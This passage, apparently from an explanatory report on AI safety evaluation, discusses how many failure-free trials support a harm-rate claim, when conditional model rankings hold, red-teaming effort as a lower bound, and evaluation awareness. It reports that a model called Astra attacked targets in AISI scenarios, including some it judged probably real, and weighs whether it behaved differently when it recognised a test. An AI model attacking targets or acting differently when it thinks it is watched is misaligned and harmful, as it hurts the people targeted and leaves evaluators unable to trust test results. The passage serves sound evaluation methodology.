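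Kaur also argues that safety benchmarks have some value. If a model completes 458 independent trials without a failure, the odds that its harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% increase tenfold. For harm rates a thousand times lower, the same increase would take about 460,000 trials without a failure. An evaluator can calculate in advance which claims a test of a given size could support.

A conditional ranking is most useful when deployment resembles its conditions. Many attackers may copy published templates without investigating the system, and a fixed set of templates is then a reasonable test. A ranking can also hold under a wide range of threat models if one candidate has the lowest failure rate in every category and for every number of attempts, but none of A, B and C meets this standard.

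This argument is weaker when attackers can devise new attacks. Any failure testers find is a real weakness, but their success rate is only a lower bound on what a more skilful attacker could achieve. If testers put much more effort into attacking A than C, C's lower rate may reflect that difference rather than greater safety.

Evaluation awareness is harder to include in the conditions, since a ranking that applies only when models know they are being tested is of little use to a developer. The developer can still work out how strong the effect would have to be to reverse the order. In AISI's scenarios, Astra's rate would have to fall from 29.2% to below 6.3%, so recognition of the simulation would have to account for at least 78% of Astra's attacks and none of Sol's. Souly and colleagues can't rule this out, but Astra also attacked targets that it had called probably real, which is evidence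 against an effect that large.
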